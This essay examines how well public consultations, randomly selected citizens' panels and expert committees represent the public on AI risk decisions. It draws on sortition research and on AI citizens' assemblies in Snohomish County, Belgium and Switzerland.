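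The regulator could give more weight to replies from underrepresented ages or regions to correct for who replied. This helps only if it removes the difference in views between people who reply and people who don't. If developers write in more often than their neighbours of the same age, the weighted result will still overstate support for the release. A campaign against AI could bias the replies the other way by persuading its supporters to write. The regulator can't tell from the replies which way they are biased.

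Canada's consultation on its AI strategy in October 2025 shows the limits of attracting more replies. It lasted 30 days and drew more than 11,000 responses, or about one for every 3,600 people, a far higher rate than in any of the other three countries. The department in charge used commercial language models to help sort and summarise them, which is understandable, since an official who spent five minutes on each response would need about 900 hours to read them all. But the software couldn't make the people who replied more typical of Canada. Some of the groups that had objected to the consultation later organised their own, which also had to deal with self-selection.

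Automatic summaries can also lose the unusual details that consultations are best at finding. If one nurse among the 11,000 explained that a hospital's AI system fails whenever the night shift enters readings in a different order, a summary of common themes might reduce this to "concerns about reliability in health care" and omit the detail needed to fix the fault. Officials can guard against this by having people read the unusual replies in full and publishing all replies with names removed, so that outsiders can check the summary. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the Canadian government does not publish all the comments it receives, for privacy reasons.

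The nurse's reply is valuable even if nobody else in the country has noticed the fault, and even if every other reply came from a software company. Officials should therefore read consultation replies closely to learn what could go wrong, but they shouldn't count them to find out how much risk people would accept. For that they also need to hear from the bus driver who has no strong opinion about AI yet, belongs to no organisation that works on it, and would never think of writing in.

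## Is a randomly selected panel of citizens more representative?

Members of a citizens' panel are usually chosen by *sortition*, a lottery that is typically adjusted so that the group matches the population on certain traits. Organisers usually call a large or formal panel a citizens' assembly. The regulator writes to people first, so a bus driver doesn't have to follow AI policy or join an organisation to be invited. This removes one big source of bias in open consultations, but some self-selection remains because people can ignore the invitation.

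### From 10,000 letters to 50 people

Suppose the regulator writes to 10,000 randomly chosen adults in a country where 40% of adults are graduates, and 500 volunteer. That 5% response rate would be good, since *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical rates at 2–5%. But 300 of the 500 volunteers are graduates. If the regulator drew 50 of the volunteers at random, it would expect about 30 graduates, while a panel that matched the country would have 20. It therefore sets quotas of 20 graduates and 30 non-graduates, and draws each group separately.

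| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Letters (approximate) | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Volunteers | 300 | 200 |
| Share who volunteer | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Seats | 20 | 30 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 6.7% | 15% |
| Seats per letter | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A graduate who volunteers is less than half as likely to be selected as a volunteer without a degree. This exactly offsets the fact that graduates are more than twice as likely to volunteer, so each group gets one seat for every 200 letters, though the difference may seem unfair to the graduate.

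### Making the chances as equal as possible

Real panels also have quotas for gender, age, region and other traits. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), a typical medium-sized panel has 20 to 30 quotas. The regulator can no longer sort the volunteers into two groups, because filling the quota for older men may use up the seats for graduates.

Organisers used to rely on software that picked people one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a panel that met the quotas, but it left some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. In the largest pool that Flanigan and colleagues studied, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. The average chance of selection was 6.4%, but the lowest was at most 0.03%. Volunteers with very low chances tended to have several traits that were common in the pool, such as a degree.

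Flanigan and colleagues' method, Leximin, builds a list of whole panels that satisfy the quotas and gives each one a probability. It sets these probabilities so that the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected is as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It then uses these probabilities to draw one panel at random. In the pool of 1,727 people, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

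Suppose six people volunteer for a panel of two: two young women, two older men, one young man and one older woman. The quotas require one man and one woman, one of them young and the other older. Pairing either young woman with either older man gives four valid panels, and pairing the young man with the older woman gives a fifth. If the organiser picks one of the five at random, the young man and the older woman each have a 1 in 5 chance of being chosen, while everyone else has a 2 in 5 chance. Leximin would give the fifth panel a probability of 1/3 and split the other 2/3 equally among the first four, so that all six people have a 1 in 3 chance.

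An organiser might want more than equal chances. De Azevedo and Gölz object that Leximin-style methods use only a small number of the possible panels. In the example, Leximin could pair each young woman with only one of the older men. Everyone would still have a 1 in 3 chance, but some people could never serve together. Their basic method gives every valid panel the same chance, as in the 1-in-5 draw, which makes the result as unpredictable as possible and leaves the organiser less room for hidden choices. They could run it on 78 of 86 real selection problems. A second version is designed to keep people's chances nearly equal while spreading the draw over as many panels as possible.

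Volunteers can also improve their chances by lying. A graduate who hides her degree from the regulator raises her chance of a seat from 6.7% to about 15%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) finds Leximin especially vulnerable to such lies because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. Limiting the highest chances instead often leaves many people with no chance at all.

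The public can watch the draw however the organiser sets the probabilities. For a panel in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped turn Leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels, and lottery machines produced the three digits that picked one. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them, which is a clearer explanation than ministers usually give when they appoint a philosopher to an advisory board.

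### The people who throw the letter away

Quotas can correct only for traits that the organiser measures. Suppose a quarter of the non-graduates who received letters are keen on politics, and 8% of them volunteer, making up 120 of the 200 non-graduate volunteers. On average, people who are keen on politics would fill 18 of the 30 non-graduate seats, when their share of the population would give them seven or eight. The panel would meet every quota but still overrepresent people who are keen on politics, which could affect how it thinks about AI.

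Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, ran a large field experiment with a citizens' assembly in Austria. Participants recruited with standard invitations differed from the population in *locus of control*, which is how far people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, control what happens to them. Someone who feels in control of her life might be more willing to accept a new technology, or more confident that regulation will work. Few organisers would think of setting a quota for this trait.

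The political scientist Christopher Achen thinks self-selection is a severe problem for citizens' assemblies. In a symposium introduced by Mansbridge, he writes that such assemblies "sing with an educated upper-middle-class accent". He notes that 80% of the people drawn for an assembly in Iceland declined to take part, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people held more than double their proportionate share of the seats.

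Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale whose book *Open Democracy* was the subject of the symposium, replies that quotas, payment and free childcare can correct much of this, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. She is right about parliaments, and panels are also more representative than committees of professors. Her reply is weaker on unmeasured traits, because organisers can't set a quota for everything that makes people volunteer. Some reformers would make service compulsory, like jury duty. Panels would then be closer to a true random sample, but people with no interest in AI would be forced to spend several weekends on it.

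Bias of this kind could also reduce public support for a panel. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a panel could make respondents see a decision process as much more legitimate, but even a slight bias in the panel's make-up substantially reduced this benefit, and larger biases could eliminate it.

### How much can 50 people tell us?

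Even if everyone accepted the invitation, a small panel could differ from the country by chance. *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) notes that most panels have about 70 members or fewer, whereas the political scientist Robert Dahl, an early advocate, suggested 1,000. For simple random samples of different sizes, the table shows the 95% margin of error on an evenly divided question and, in the last column, the chance that nobody on the panel belongs to a group that makes up 2% of the population.

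| Members | Margin of error | Chance of missing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 36% |
| 70 | 12 points | 24% |
| 200 | 7 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | Almost zero |

If a group makes up 2% of the population, the chance that a randomly selected panel of 50 includes none of its members is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. A regulator relying on that panel could easily miss the community that a faulty welfare algorithm harms most.

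Votes are unreliable too. If 60% of the country would block the new AI model's release and 40% would allow it, a random panel of 50 would still have about a 6% chance of containing more supporters than opponents. A vote of 27 to 23 would be weak evidence of what most of the country thinks, but 45 to 5 would be hard to explain by chance.

Quotas help with some of this, since the regulator can reserve a seat for the small group. But they usually cover one trait at a time. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that the right numbers of women and of young people do not guarantee the right number of young women. A panel with 25 women and ten young people could have no young women. De Azevedo and Gölz found that their method tended to produce a better mix of such combinations than Leximin-style methods.

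Whether to reserve a seat depends on what the panel is for. Brown (2006) distinguishes a statistical sample, where each group has its proportionate share, from a cross-section, which includes at least one person from every group that matters to the topic (*Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*). A cross-section, like a panel of discourses, is better for discussion than for counting votes.

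### In what sense does the panel represent anyone?

Brown doubts that a lottery gives the people it selects the right to speak for others. Those who are not selected might agree to use a lottery, but the draw itself does not express their consent to anything. In his view, being selected gives panel members the authority to contribute their own experience and judgement, not to act on anyone's behalf. Legal juries make binding decisions about cases, but they do not write new laws.

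A lottery gives people an equal probability of taking part, which is different from an equal opportunity. A bus driver can choose to vote, join a union or write to the regulator, but he can't choose to join the panel if his name isn't drawn. In ancient Athens, by contrast, citizens had to volunteer before officials drew lots for most public posts.

Panel members are not accountable to the public in the usual sense either. Nobody can vote them out, and their role ends when the panel does. They do have to give reasons to one another. Brown notes that some panels have also persuaded lawmakers to promise to either adopt the recommendations or explain publicly why not, but this makes the lawmakers more accountable rather than the panel.

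Brown thinks panels represent the public mainly by including people with varied experiences and by reaching an informed judgement about the public interest. He therefore values their advice, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for everyone else's thinking. If a panel could tell people what they would think after careful discussion, they might reasonably see no need to discuss the issue themselves.

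Panel members do not always see themselves as representatives. The legal scholar Ethan Leib, another contributor to the symposium, cites figures for the 150 people on France's citizens' convention on climate change. About 35% said they spoke only for themselves. Another 25 people said they spoke for people like themselves, 24 for a cause, and 22 for the public. Leib suggests borrowing from juries by having panel members take an oath and reminding them that their job is to serve the public interest.

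### Why should the bus driver defer to them?

Suppose 30 of the 50 panel members oppose the release at the start. After three weekends of evidence and discussion, 30 support it. The bus driver, who was not on the panel, has opposed the release all along. Should he now accept that the regulator may go ahead?

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Cristina Lafont argues that citizens who are not on a panel have no good reason to defer to it. Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, supports public deliberation but opposes letting panels make binding decisions. She considers two possible reasons for deferring, which she calls the filter and the mirror.

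The filter is the claim that discussion and evidence improve people's judgement. If this is why the panel should decide, Lafont asks, why choose ordinary citizens? A group of specialists might judge better, and so might a panel that included some foreigners or excluded people with a personal stake. Taken to its conclusion, the argument supports rule by the best informed. It also counts against elections, because most voters have not spent three weekends studying the issues.

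The mirror argument is that panel members are like everyone else, so people can trust the panel to reach the conclusions they would have reached themselves. This may be roughly true when the panel first meets. But the discussion is meant to change minds, and once it has, the panel no longer thinks like the public. The bus driver also can't tell whether he would have changed his mind with the new majority or been one of the 20 who heard the same evidence and still said no. If he finds the arguments in the panel's report convincing, he can support the release, but then he is trusting his own judgement rather than deferring to the panel.

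Lafont particularly worries that panels could become "the ultimate usurpers" of the people's voice because they look so much like the people. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics, she also objects to the term "citizen-representatives" and compares it to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people.

Her argument is strong against giving a panel the final word, but weaker against giving its advice a lot of weight. If the regulator ignores the panel, it will have to rely more on officials, companies or polls of people who have barely thought about the question. The regulator could also publish why members changed their minds. If most of those who shared the bus driver's original worries dropped them after hearing how the company would limit access to the model, he would have some reason to reconsider, even if he eventually decided they were wrong.

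Lafont accepts advisory uses like this. A group with an unpopular view could point out that a representative panel came to share it after hearing the evidence, and use this to reopen a debate the majority considered closed. The bus driver would still decide what he thinks, and the panel's conclusion would be one more argument for him to answer.

In past referendums, voters often haven't followed panels' recommendations. According to Achen, voters in British Columbia nearly adopted a citizens' assembly's proposal for a new electoral system, then rejected the idea by wide margins in two later referendums that got more publicity. Irish voters, however, agreed with their assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion. Achen gives the assemblies little credit because polls already showed majorities for change. Landemore replies that a panel that agrees with the public is doing what a representative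 body should, and that politicians had avoided both issues for decades.

When voters reject a panel's proposal, it is hard to tell whether the panel's members were unusual from the start or changed their minds because of what they learned. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher et al., 2025) separated these explanations by comparing members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers who had not been selected and with a sample of the population. It found that taking part made people much better informed about how wealth is distributed and brought their views on tax closer together, notably around a €1 million allowance. So discussion changed people's views, as Lafont says it must, and a panel on AI would probably also end up with views somewhat different from the public's.

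### Lotteries instead of elections

Landemore (2017) argues in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* that randomly selected citizens can do more than give advice. In her view, elections hand power to an elite because people usually need money or connections to win. Voters can approve or reject their leaders every few years but have little control over which questions those leaders discuss. In her alternative, open democracy, randomly selected citizens do much of the work of making laws. They serve for a limited time, and everyone has the same chance of becoming a representative.

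An equal chance of selection would mean little to the bus driver unless he had a realistic chance of serving. In a country with a million adults that held 100 panels of 50 people every year, he would have about a 22% chance of serving at least once in 50 years if everyone accepted their invitation. In a country with 40 million adults and the same number of panels, his chance would be less than 1%. In both countries, most people would have to live with decisions made by others.

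Landemore therefore adds ways for everyone else to take part. Citizens could propose laws, comment online while an assembly is discussing a question, and vote in referendums. This answers part of Brown's complaint, since the bus driver could at least take part in these ways if he wasn't selected by lottery. Referendums also partly answer Lafont, because the public could reject what an assembly proposed.

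Some critics in the symposium still thought that open democracy gave the public as a whole too little to do. Peter Stone, who studies lotteries in politics, doubted that a system deserves the name "popular rule" if the people rarely act together. Daniela Cammack, who studies ancient Greek politics, argued that when everyone is free to attend a meeting, we can infer that those who stay away are content to let others decide, but we can't infer this about people who weren't picked in a lottery. Landemore answered that the system as a whole needs referendums to be legitimate. She prefers lotteries to open meetings because meetings take a lot of time and attract an unrepresentative crowd.

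Leib was concerned about accountability. Jurors can also reach a bad verdict without fear of losing their seats, but they work under a judge and within rules that other institutions enforce. Landemore largely accepted the comparison with juries, and she would keep basic rights that protect minorities. She also told the symposium that any real reform would probably mix lotteries with elections, at least in countries that already hold elections.

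The case for choosing a panel by lottery seems strongest on issues that elections handle badly. Elected politicians may ignore AI because few people base their vote on it, while a panel can spend all its time on one question. But the argument that everyone should have an equal chance of being selected is about fairness, and doesn't depend on what the panel knows or how well it reflects public opinion. People who accept that argument could still want someone they can remove from office to make the final decision.

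### When the panel goes home

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation. It says that occasional panels can be useful, but that strangers who meet for a few weeks probably cannot do the work of parties, unions and social movements. Members of lasting organisations work out together what they want, gain the power to bargain for it, and have a reason to keep a compromise because they will have to deal with the other side again.

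The essay's best example is an American algorithm for deciding which patients should receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to include patients and donors' families. The groups had different ideas of fairness and argued for about ten years before they reached a rough compromise that most of them could accept. A panel of 50 randomly selected citizens could have recommended a formula much sooner, but it would no longer have existed when a hospital refused to follow the formula or new evidence showed that it disadvantaged some patients.

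A citizens' panel that advises on AI disbands after its last meeting, which is a serious weakness. An AI company will still have lawyers and lobbyists who can ask the regulator to soften the panel's conditions, and the panel will no longer be there to object. A union or a patients' group could watch for such requests instead.

Patients waiting for a kidney know who they are and have a powerful reason to organise. But if catastrophic AI risk adds 1 in 100,000 to everyone's annual risk of death, hardly anyone will give up their evenings for ten years to fight it. When risk is spread this thinly, organised groups may mainly represent people with other interests in the model, and a lottery is one of the few ways to include people who have only the risk in common. The essay acknowledges that it exaggerates the contrast between the two approaches, and there is no obvious reason a regulator couldn't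 use both.

### Fifty citizens or ten scholars?

The regulator could instead appoint ten social scientists and philosophers. The table compares this committee with a well-run citizens' panel on the four tests of representation.

| Test | Citizens' panel | Committee of scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Weak, though officials cannot pick individual members | Weak, and officials usually pick the members |
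| Accountability | Weak | Weak |
| Descriptive representation | Fairly strong on traits with quotas, uncertain on others | Weak |
| Substantive representation | Probably better on values, if the evidence is balanced | Varies by topic, and hard to check without asking the public |

A lottery has a modest advantage on authorisation. A minister who wants a friendly committee can choose professors whose published views she likes, but she can't choose panel members this way when they are drawn by lottery. She can still influence the panel through its question, speakers and briefing papers.

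Accountability is the panel's weakest point, and scholars are slightly more accountable in one respect. A professor who misrepresents the evidence may lose the respect of colleagues who understand it, while a panel member has no professional reputation to protect. But a professor may also soften her advice so that the regulator invites her back, which a panel member has much less reason to do.

The panel's clearest advantage is that it can include bus drivers, carers and people without degrees in roughly the same proportions as the population, so its members don't need to guess how such people would react to the evidence. Lafont objects to asking citizens to defer to powerful panels, but she also criticises "expertocratic shortcuts", and her objection applies at least as strongly to scholars. A bus driver has no more reason to defer to a philosopher about which risks are worth taking than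 to 50 people chosen by lottery, and the panel's members are more likely than the philosopher's colleagues to share the driver's circumstances.

A well-run panel is more representative than a committee of scholars, mainly because of who is on it. But it still isn't representative in the way a parliament is, because nobody outside the panel authorised its members or can dismiss them.

### What should the regulator ask?

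A panel would be a poor way to estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The Condorcet jury theorem, which Brown discusses, says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, as long as each person judges independently and is more likely than not to be right. If 51 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, their majority will be right about 76% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 24%. On a technical question about how a model behaves, members could easily be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding more of them would then make the majority less reliable.

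Whether to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 is a different kind of question because it has no correct answer. Random selection is useful because people's circumstances affect how they answer. Someone with a sick child may see the promise of new medicines differently from someone who expects to lose her job to the model.

Panels could also set priorities. A regulator with 100 inspectors has to decide how many to assign to biased hiring software and how many to biological weapons. Experts can estimate what each inspector would achieve, and a panel can say which harms it most wants to prevent.

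Many questions mix facts and values, so the regulator would need to separate the two. If the company offers to release the model only to hospitals, engineers should first estimate how much this would reduce the risk. The panel could then consider whether the remaining risk is worth the benefit to patients. Panel members should also be able to question the estimate, for example by asking why it counts only deaths.

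Tiny probabilities are hard for anyone to grasp, so the regulator should present them in several ways. It could describe a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as about a 1% chance over a century, and compare it with risks that people already accept. A panel that heard only the annual figure might be much less worried than one that heard only the figure for a century.

A randomly selected national panel would still leave out some people with a stake in the answer. A farmer in another country shares the risk, but a national lottery can't select him. The panel could hear from people in other countries as witnesses, or several countries could hold panels on the same question, but a panel in one country can't accept the risk on his behalf.

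Finally, a panel takes months to organise, so it can't respond to an emergency, such as the possible theft of a model, or meet every time a company wants to release one. It would be more useful to ask the panel in advance for general limits, such as the highest yearly chance of catastrophe it would accept for a major medical benefit, and the highest it would accept for a better shopping assistant. The regulator could apply those limits to many models, though experts would still have to estimate whether each model stayed within them.

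## What have public panels on AI done, and who acted on the results?

Public panels on AI have mostly dealt with everyday questions, not with whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. An American county asked residents how its staff should use AI. Belgium's government asked citizens how AI should develop in Europe, and a Swiss university let its panel choose the issues. All three organisers chose panel members by lottery from people who had answered invitation letters.

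| | Snohomish County, 2026 | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | A non-profit, with the county council's support | The foreign ministry | A university's AI centre |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| Members | 29 (some organisers say 40) | 60 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Three weekends | Two weekends |
| Result | 35 recommendations | Nine messages | 20 proposals |

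### A county asks how to use AI

In 2025, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported that city officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Nate Nehring, a council member in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, noticed the stories and sponsored a resolution supporting a citizens' assembly on the county's use of AI.

KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Its reporter had worked on the earlier stories and answered the members' questions about them, so it isn't entirely independent. But it includes complaints that the organisers would probably have left out.

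The members included a police officer in training, a retired engineer, a social worker and a software engineer who used AI every day. Each received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. On the first weekend, the members learned that the county already had licence plate cameras and an AI tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member wondered aloud why they were there if the county was already using these systems.

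Sources disagree on how many people took part in the Snohomish County assembly. KNKX and Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, both give 29. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work in May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an event page that lists one of the organisers as a speaker, also gives 40. The voting figures suggest that the journalists' number is right for the end of the process. One recommendation received 79%, which fits 23 votes out of 29, whereas no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%. If 40 people started and 29 finished, more than a quarter dropped out, and the final group may have matched the county less well than the organisers intended.

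A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. Under them, the county would tell residents when AI has helped answer their emails, leave final decisions to people, and give residents legal recourse if their data leaks. Members also wanted an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

The recommendation that got 79% was for the county to use AI as a tool for its employees but not to replace a whole department. With 29 people voting, one more vote would have passed it. The organisers still put it in the final report, along with other proposals that got more than half the votes. This was sensible, because a high threshold favours recommendations that hardly anyone objects to. A council member who read only the 35 recommendations that passed would not learn that the assembly had argued hard about jobs and nearly agreed.

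Some members thought the organisers had defined the question too narrowly. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the facilitators eventually agreed to attach as an appendix. The organisers replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls.

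The members also never heard from the county employees whose work they were writing rules for. The county executive's office kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Employees might have tried to defend systems they had chosen, but they could also have explained which rules would be hard to follow. The organisers could have got this information with little risk by letting members question staff and a critic in the same session.

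### Belgium's panel grew less worried

Belgium convened a panel on AI as part of its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. The Belgian presidency published the organisers' own report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The organisers sent half of their invitations to people in less favourable economic circumstances, who are less likely to volunteer, and about 7% of all those invited signed up. Even so, 28 of the 60 members had been through higher education, compared with a target of about 25. The organisers also chose extra people under the age of 25, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time.

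The panel's nine messages covered work, education, the economy, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's position in the world, global agreements and human contact. For example, members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they said the power of a few mostly non-European companies could endanger democracy. Members approved all nine messages almost unanimously.

Panel members also answered the same questionnaire at the start and end. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. This last result is puzzling because, in its message on work, the panel warned of unemployment, lower pay and a threat to many professions. Perhaps members came to think governments could manage these problems, but the questionnaire doesn't show this.

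The organisers take the figures as confirmation that panels transform people's attitudes, though they accept that the figures apply only to these 60 people. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026), Brussels researchers who observed the panel, report that the organisers worried about how critical the members were in the early sessions. The organisers then changed the choice of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" this, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change in attitudes was due to their intervention.

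Petit and Oleart list other ways the organisers influenced the discussion. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none were critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. A reading and viewing list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division, along with science fiction such as *Black Mirror*. When a member pointed out that the speakers kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of military AI, a moderator interrupted. An expert briefly took up the point later.

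Petit and Oleart call the exercise *citizenwashing*, which means making it look as if a representative group of citizens is helping to decide a policy while not seriously considering what they say. They argue that the panel mostly repeated what the EU and large technology companies already wanted, such as more investment and a stronger European position in a global race.

Their evidence about the speakers is strong, but their description of the results is a little one-sided. They say the economic proposals favoured private investment and low taxes. In its report, the panel does worry about Europe falling behind, but it also suggests that a tax on robots might pay for retraining and says monopolies are not sustainable. A technology company that wanted citizens to endorse its plans would presumably have left these points out.

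### A Swiss panel recommends funding its host

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered a survey that came with the invitation, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The 177 volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The lottery that chose the final 40 members corrected for education, and 37.5% of them had been to university, compared with 49% of the volunteers.

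The assembly proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems, a label for work made by people, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. It also asked the government to fund AI research over the long term and named EPFL as an example recipient.

The university organised the assembly, and the professor who introduced members to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second works at the AI Center. His talks may have been fair. On average, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But a member who had heard only from a university's critics might have been less willing to recommend giving it money. Any scholar who organises a panel has the same conflict of interest, and here it is visible in the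 results.

The survey also shows how a panel can lose sight of severe risks. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% who were that concerned about job losses. Yet one of the assembly's five main issues was work and none was loss of control of AI, although the members asked in their preamble for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves. The members chose the issues, and they may have preferred ones they felt Switzerland could do something about. They may also have found it easier to write a proposal about retraining than about uncontrollable AI.

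Other panels have looked at specific public services. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), by researchers who ran a citizens' jury in Brussels, describes residents discussing whether AI should distribute electricity during power shortages. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* mentions a poll in which people deliberated on using AI to decide where to settle refugees, whom to send on welfare-to-work programmes and whether to grant parole. These decisions can do serious harm, for example if someone who relies on a ventilator at home loses electricity. But none of these panels considered how much risk of a catastrophe to accept.

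### Did the members understand the questions?

*Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article by the direct-democracy campaign group Mehr Demokratie, quotes an AI company's chief executive who spoke to the Snohomish assembly. He was used to questions about buying software, but the members wanted to know whether a system could be wrong about a particular person and not just on average, what happens to their data if another company buys the supplier, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a benefit. Mehr Demokratie wrote the article with AI help and wants more assemblies, so the praise for the assembly deserves some caution. The questions are still good ones, and a lawyer advising the council should ask them too.

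The members also argued about a harder technical question, which was how many errors to allow. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. A single limit for every system doesn't make much sense. If software that sorts emails sends 5% of them to the wrong department, residents wait a little longer, but if software for emergency calls misses 5% of heart attacks, people may die. The assembly didn't have to find the right number itself as long as it recognized that someone had to, and the proposed oversight board would help with this. One member explained that the board would classify each system by its risk and work out how to audit it.

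Some members of the Belgian panel recognised the limits of their knowledge. One questioned whether the panel should say anything about the economic system yet, and another thought they had too little information to treat it as a separate subject. A third abstained on one message because he felt unable to take much part in the debate. The organisers had decided not to explain how AI works because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological". Petit and Oleart object that the organisers also gave no initial briefing, so members began without a shared idea of what AI was.

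The evidence about an earlier British panel depends even more on the testimony of people involved in it. In November 2023 the advocacy group Connected by Data held a People's Panel on AI, partly because it thought the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was too narrow. In Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*, one member, Margaret Colling, recalls that she would never have expected to have "any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject, but that after four days of intensive learning she had a great deal she wanted to say. A social researcher at Connected by Data called the panel effective and useful, but her organisation had run it.

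Colling's account and the Swiss members' high ratings of the process are weak evidence of competence, because people can feel confident about a subject without understanding it. The Belgian questionnaire had no comparison group, unlike the study of Austria's assembly on wealth, so researchers can't tell what people learned on the panel from what they learned elsewhere in the same two months.

The questions from Snohomish are better evidence, because anyone can judge whether they are sensible. They suggest that ordinary people can deal well with AI in public services after a few days of preparation. With good explanations, panel members might also be able to choose between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but these cases don't test that.

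### Would experts have given the same answers?

Many of the recommendations would not surprise anyone who works on AI policy. Snohomish residents wanted human oversight, regular audits and clear notice when they are dealing with a machine, and the EU's AI Act has rules on all three or something close to them. In the Swiss survey, 90% of respondents supported telling users that they are talking to a machine, before any deliberation. A sociologist who had read a few such surveys could have told the Snohomish council to expect recommendations like these.

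The clearest disagreement with the experts was over deepfakes. The Belgian members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and asked for them to be classed as high risk. According to Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024), people at the launch of the panel's report discussed whether the Act already deals adequately with some political uses of deepfakes. So the members may have partly misunderstood the law. But they were also judging how much harm fake videos could do to people and to democracy, and correcting their understanding of the law wouldn't settle that question.

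According to a press release published by Press Club Brussels, there is "some distance" between the members' concerns and the AI Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. This suggests that the panel did not simply approve existing policy. The admission is also quite generous, since the release promotes the panel and Belgium had just helped conclude negotiations on the Act.

In Snohomish, panel members changed their minds in ways that experts on either side would not have chosen. Hillary Moralez, who calls herself a bit of a Luddite, arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI. She left thinking it could help with translation and other services for people who have trouble using them. Dhruv Raithatha, the software engineer, came to help the county get the most out of AI and began to think more about its social effects. KNKX chose which members to quote, so these two may not be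 typical.

Petit and Oleart point out that the Belgian panel did not discuss the poorly paid workers, mostly in the Global South, who prepare data for AI. Scholars would probably have raised the subject. Petit and Oleart blame the choice of speakers. They may be right, but the Americans who ranked hopes and fears about AI also put this issue low on their list, so the panel's members might have given it little space even if a speaker had brought it up. A committee that wants to consider data workers abroad still needs someone who has studied their work or, better, some of the workers.

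No group of philosophers or sociologists had the same question and the same three weekends as these panels, so it is hard to say how different their conclusions would have been. They would probably have agreed with the panels on disclosure and human oversight. But a minister who had heard only from specialists in the AI Act might not have known how strongly other people felt about deepfakes, jobs and the environment.

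### What did governments do with the results?

The summer before the assembly met, Snohomish County's council passed a resolution supporting it. The council was to receive the assembly's recommendations formally and, according to Mehr Demokratie, also agreed to respond to them. The members presented their report on 8 July 2026. A few days later, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition.

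Recognising a report commits a council to very little. Jared Mead, another council member, told Sanford that he and his colleagues probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that he would be disappointed if they filed the report away. He also admitted that he and most other elected officials had little idea how governments were using AI. New America's description of a public event in November, with Mead and Nehring among the speakers, mentions what the assembly approved but no recommendation that the county had adopted. Four months is a short time to write a local law, though. If the council adopts rules on emails and audits next year, the assembly will have had a real effect, and residents could check this by comparing the rules with the report.

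The Belgian panel had less chance of changing anything, because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel's first weekend. The organisers described the panel's views as a message to society as well as to politicians. They asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations because, they said, AI changes quickly and detailed advice would soon be out of date. That is reasonable, but a broad vision also made it easy for politicians to agree with the panel without doing anything specific. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was never meant to serve a concrete policy.

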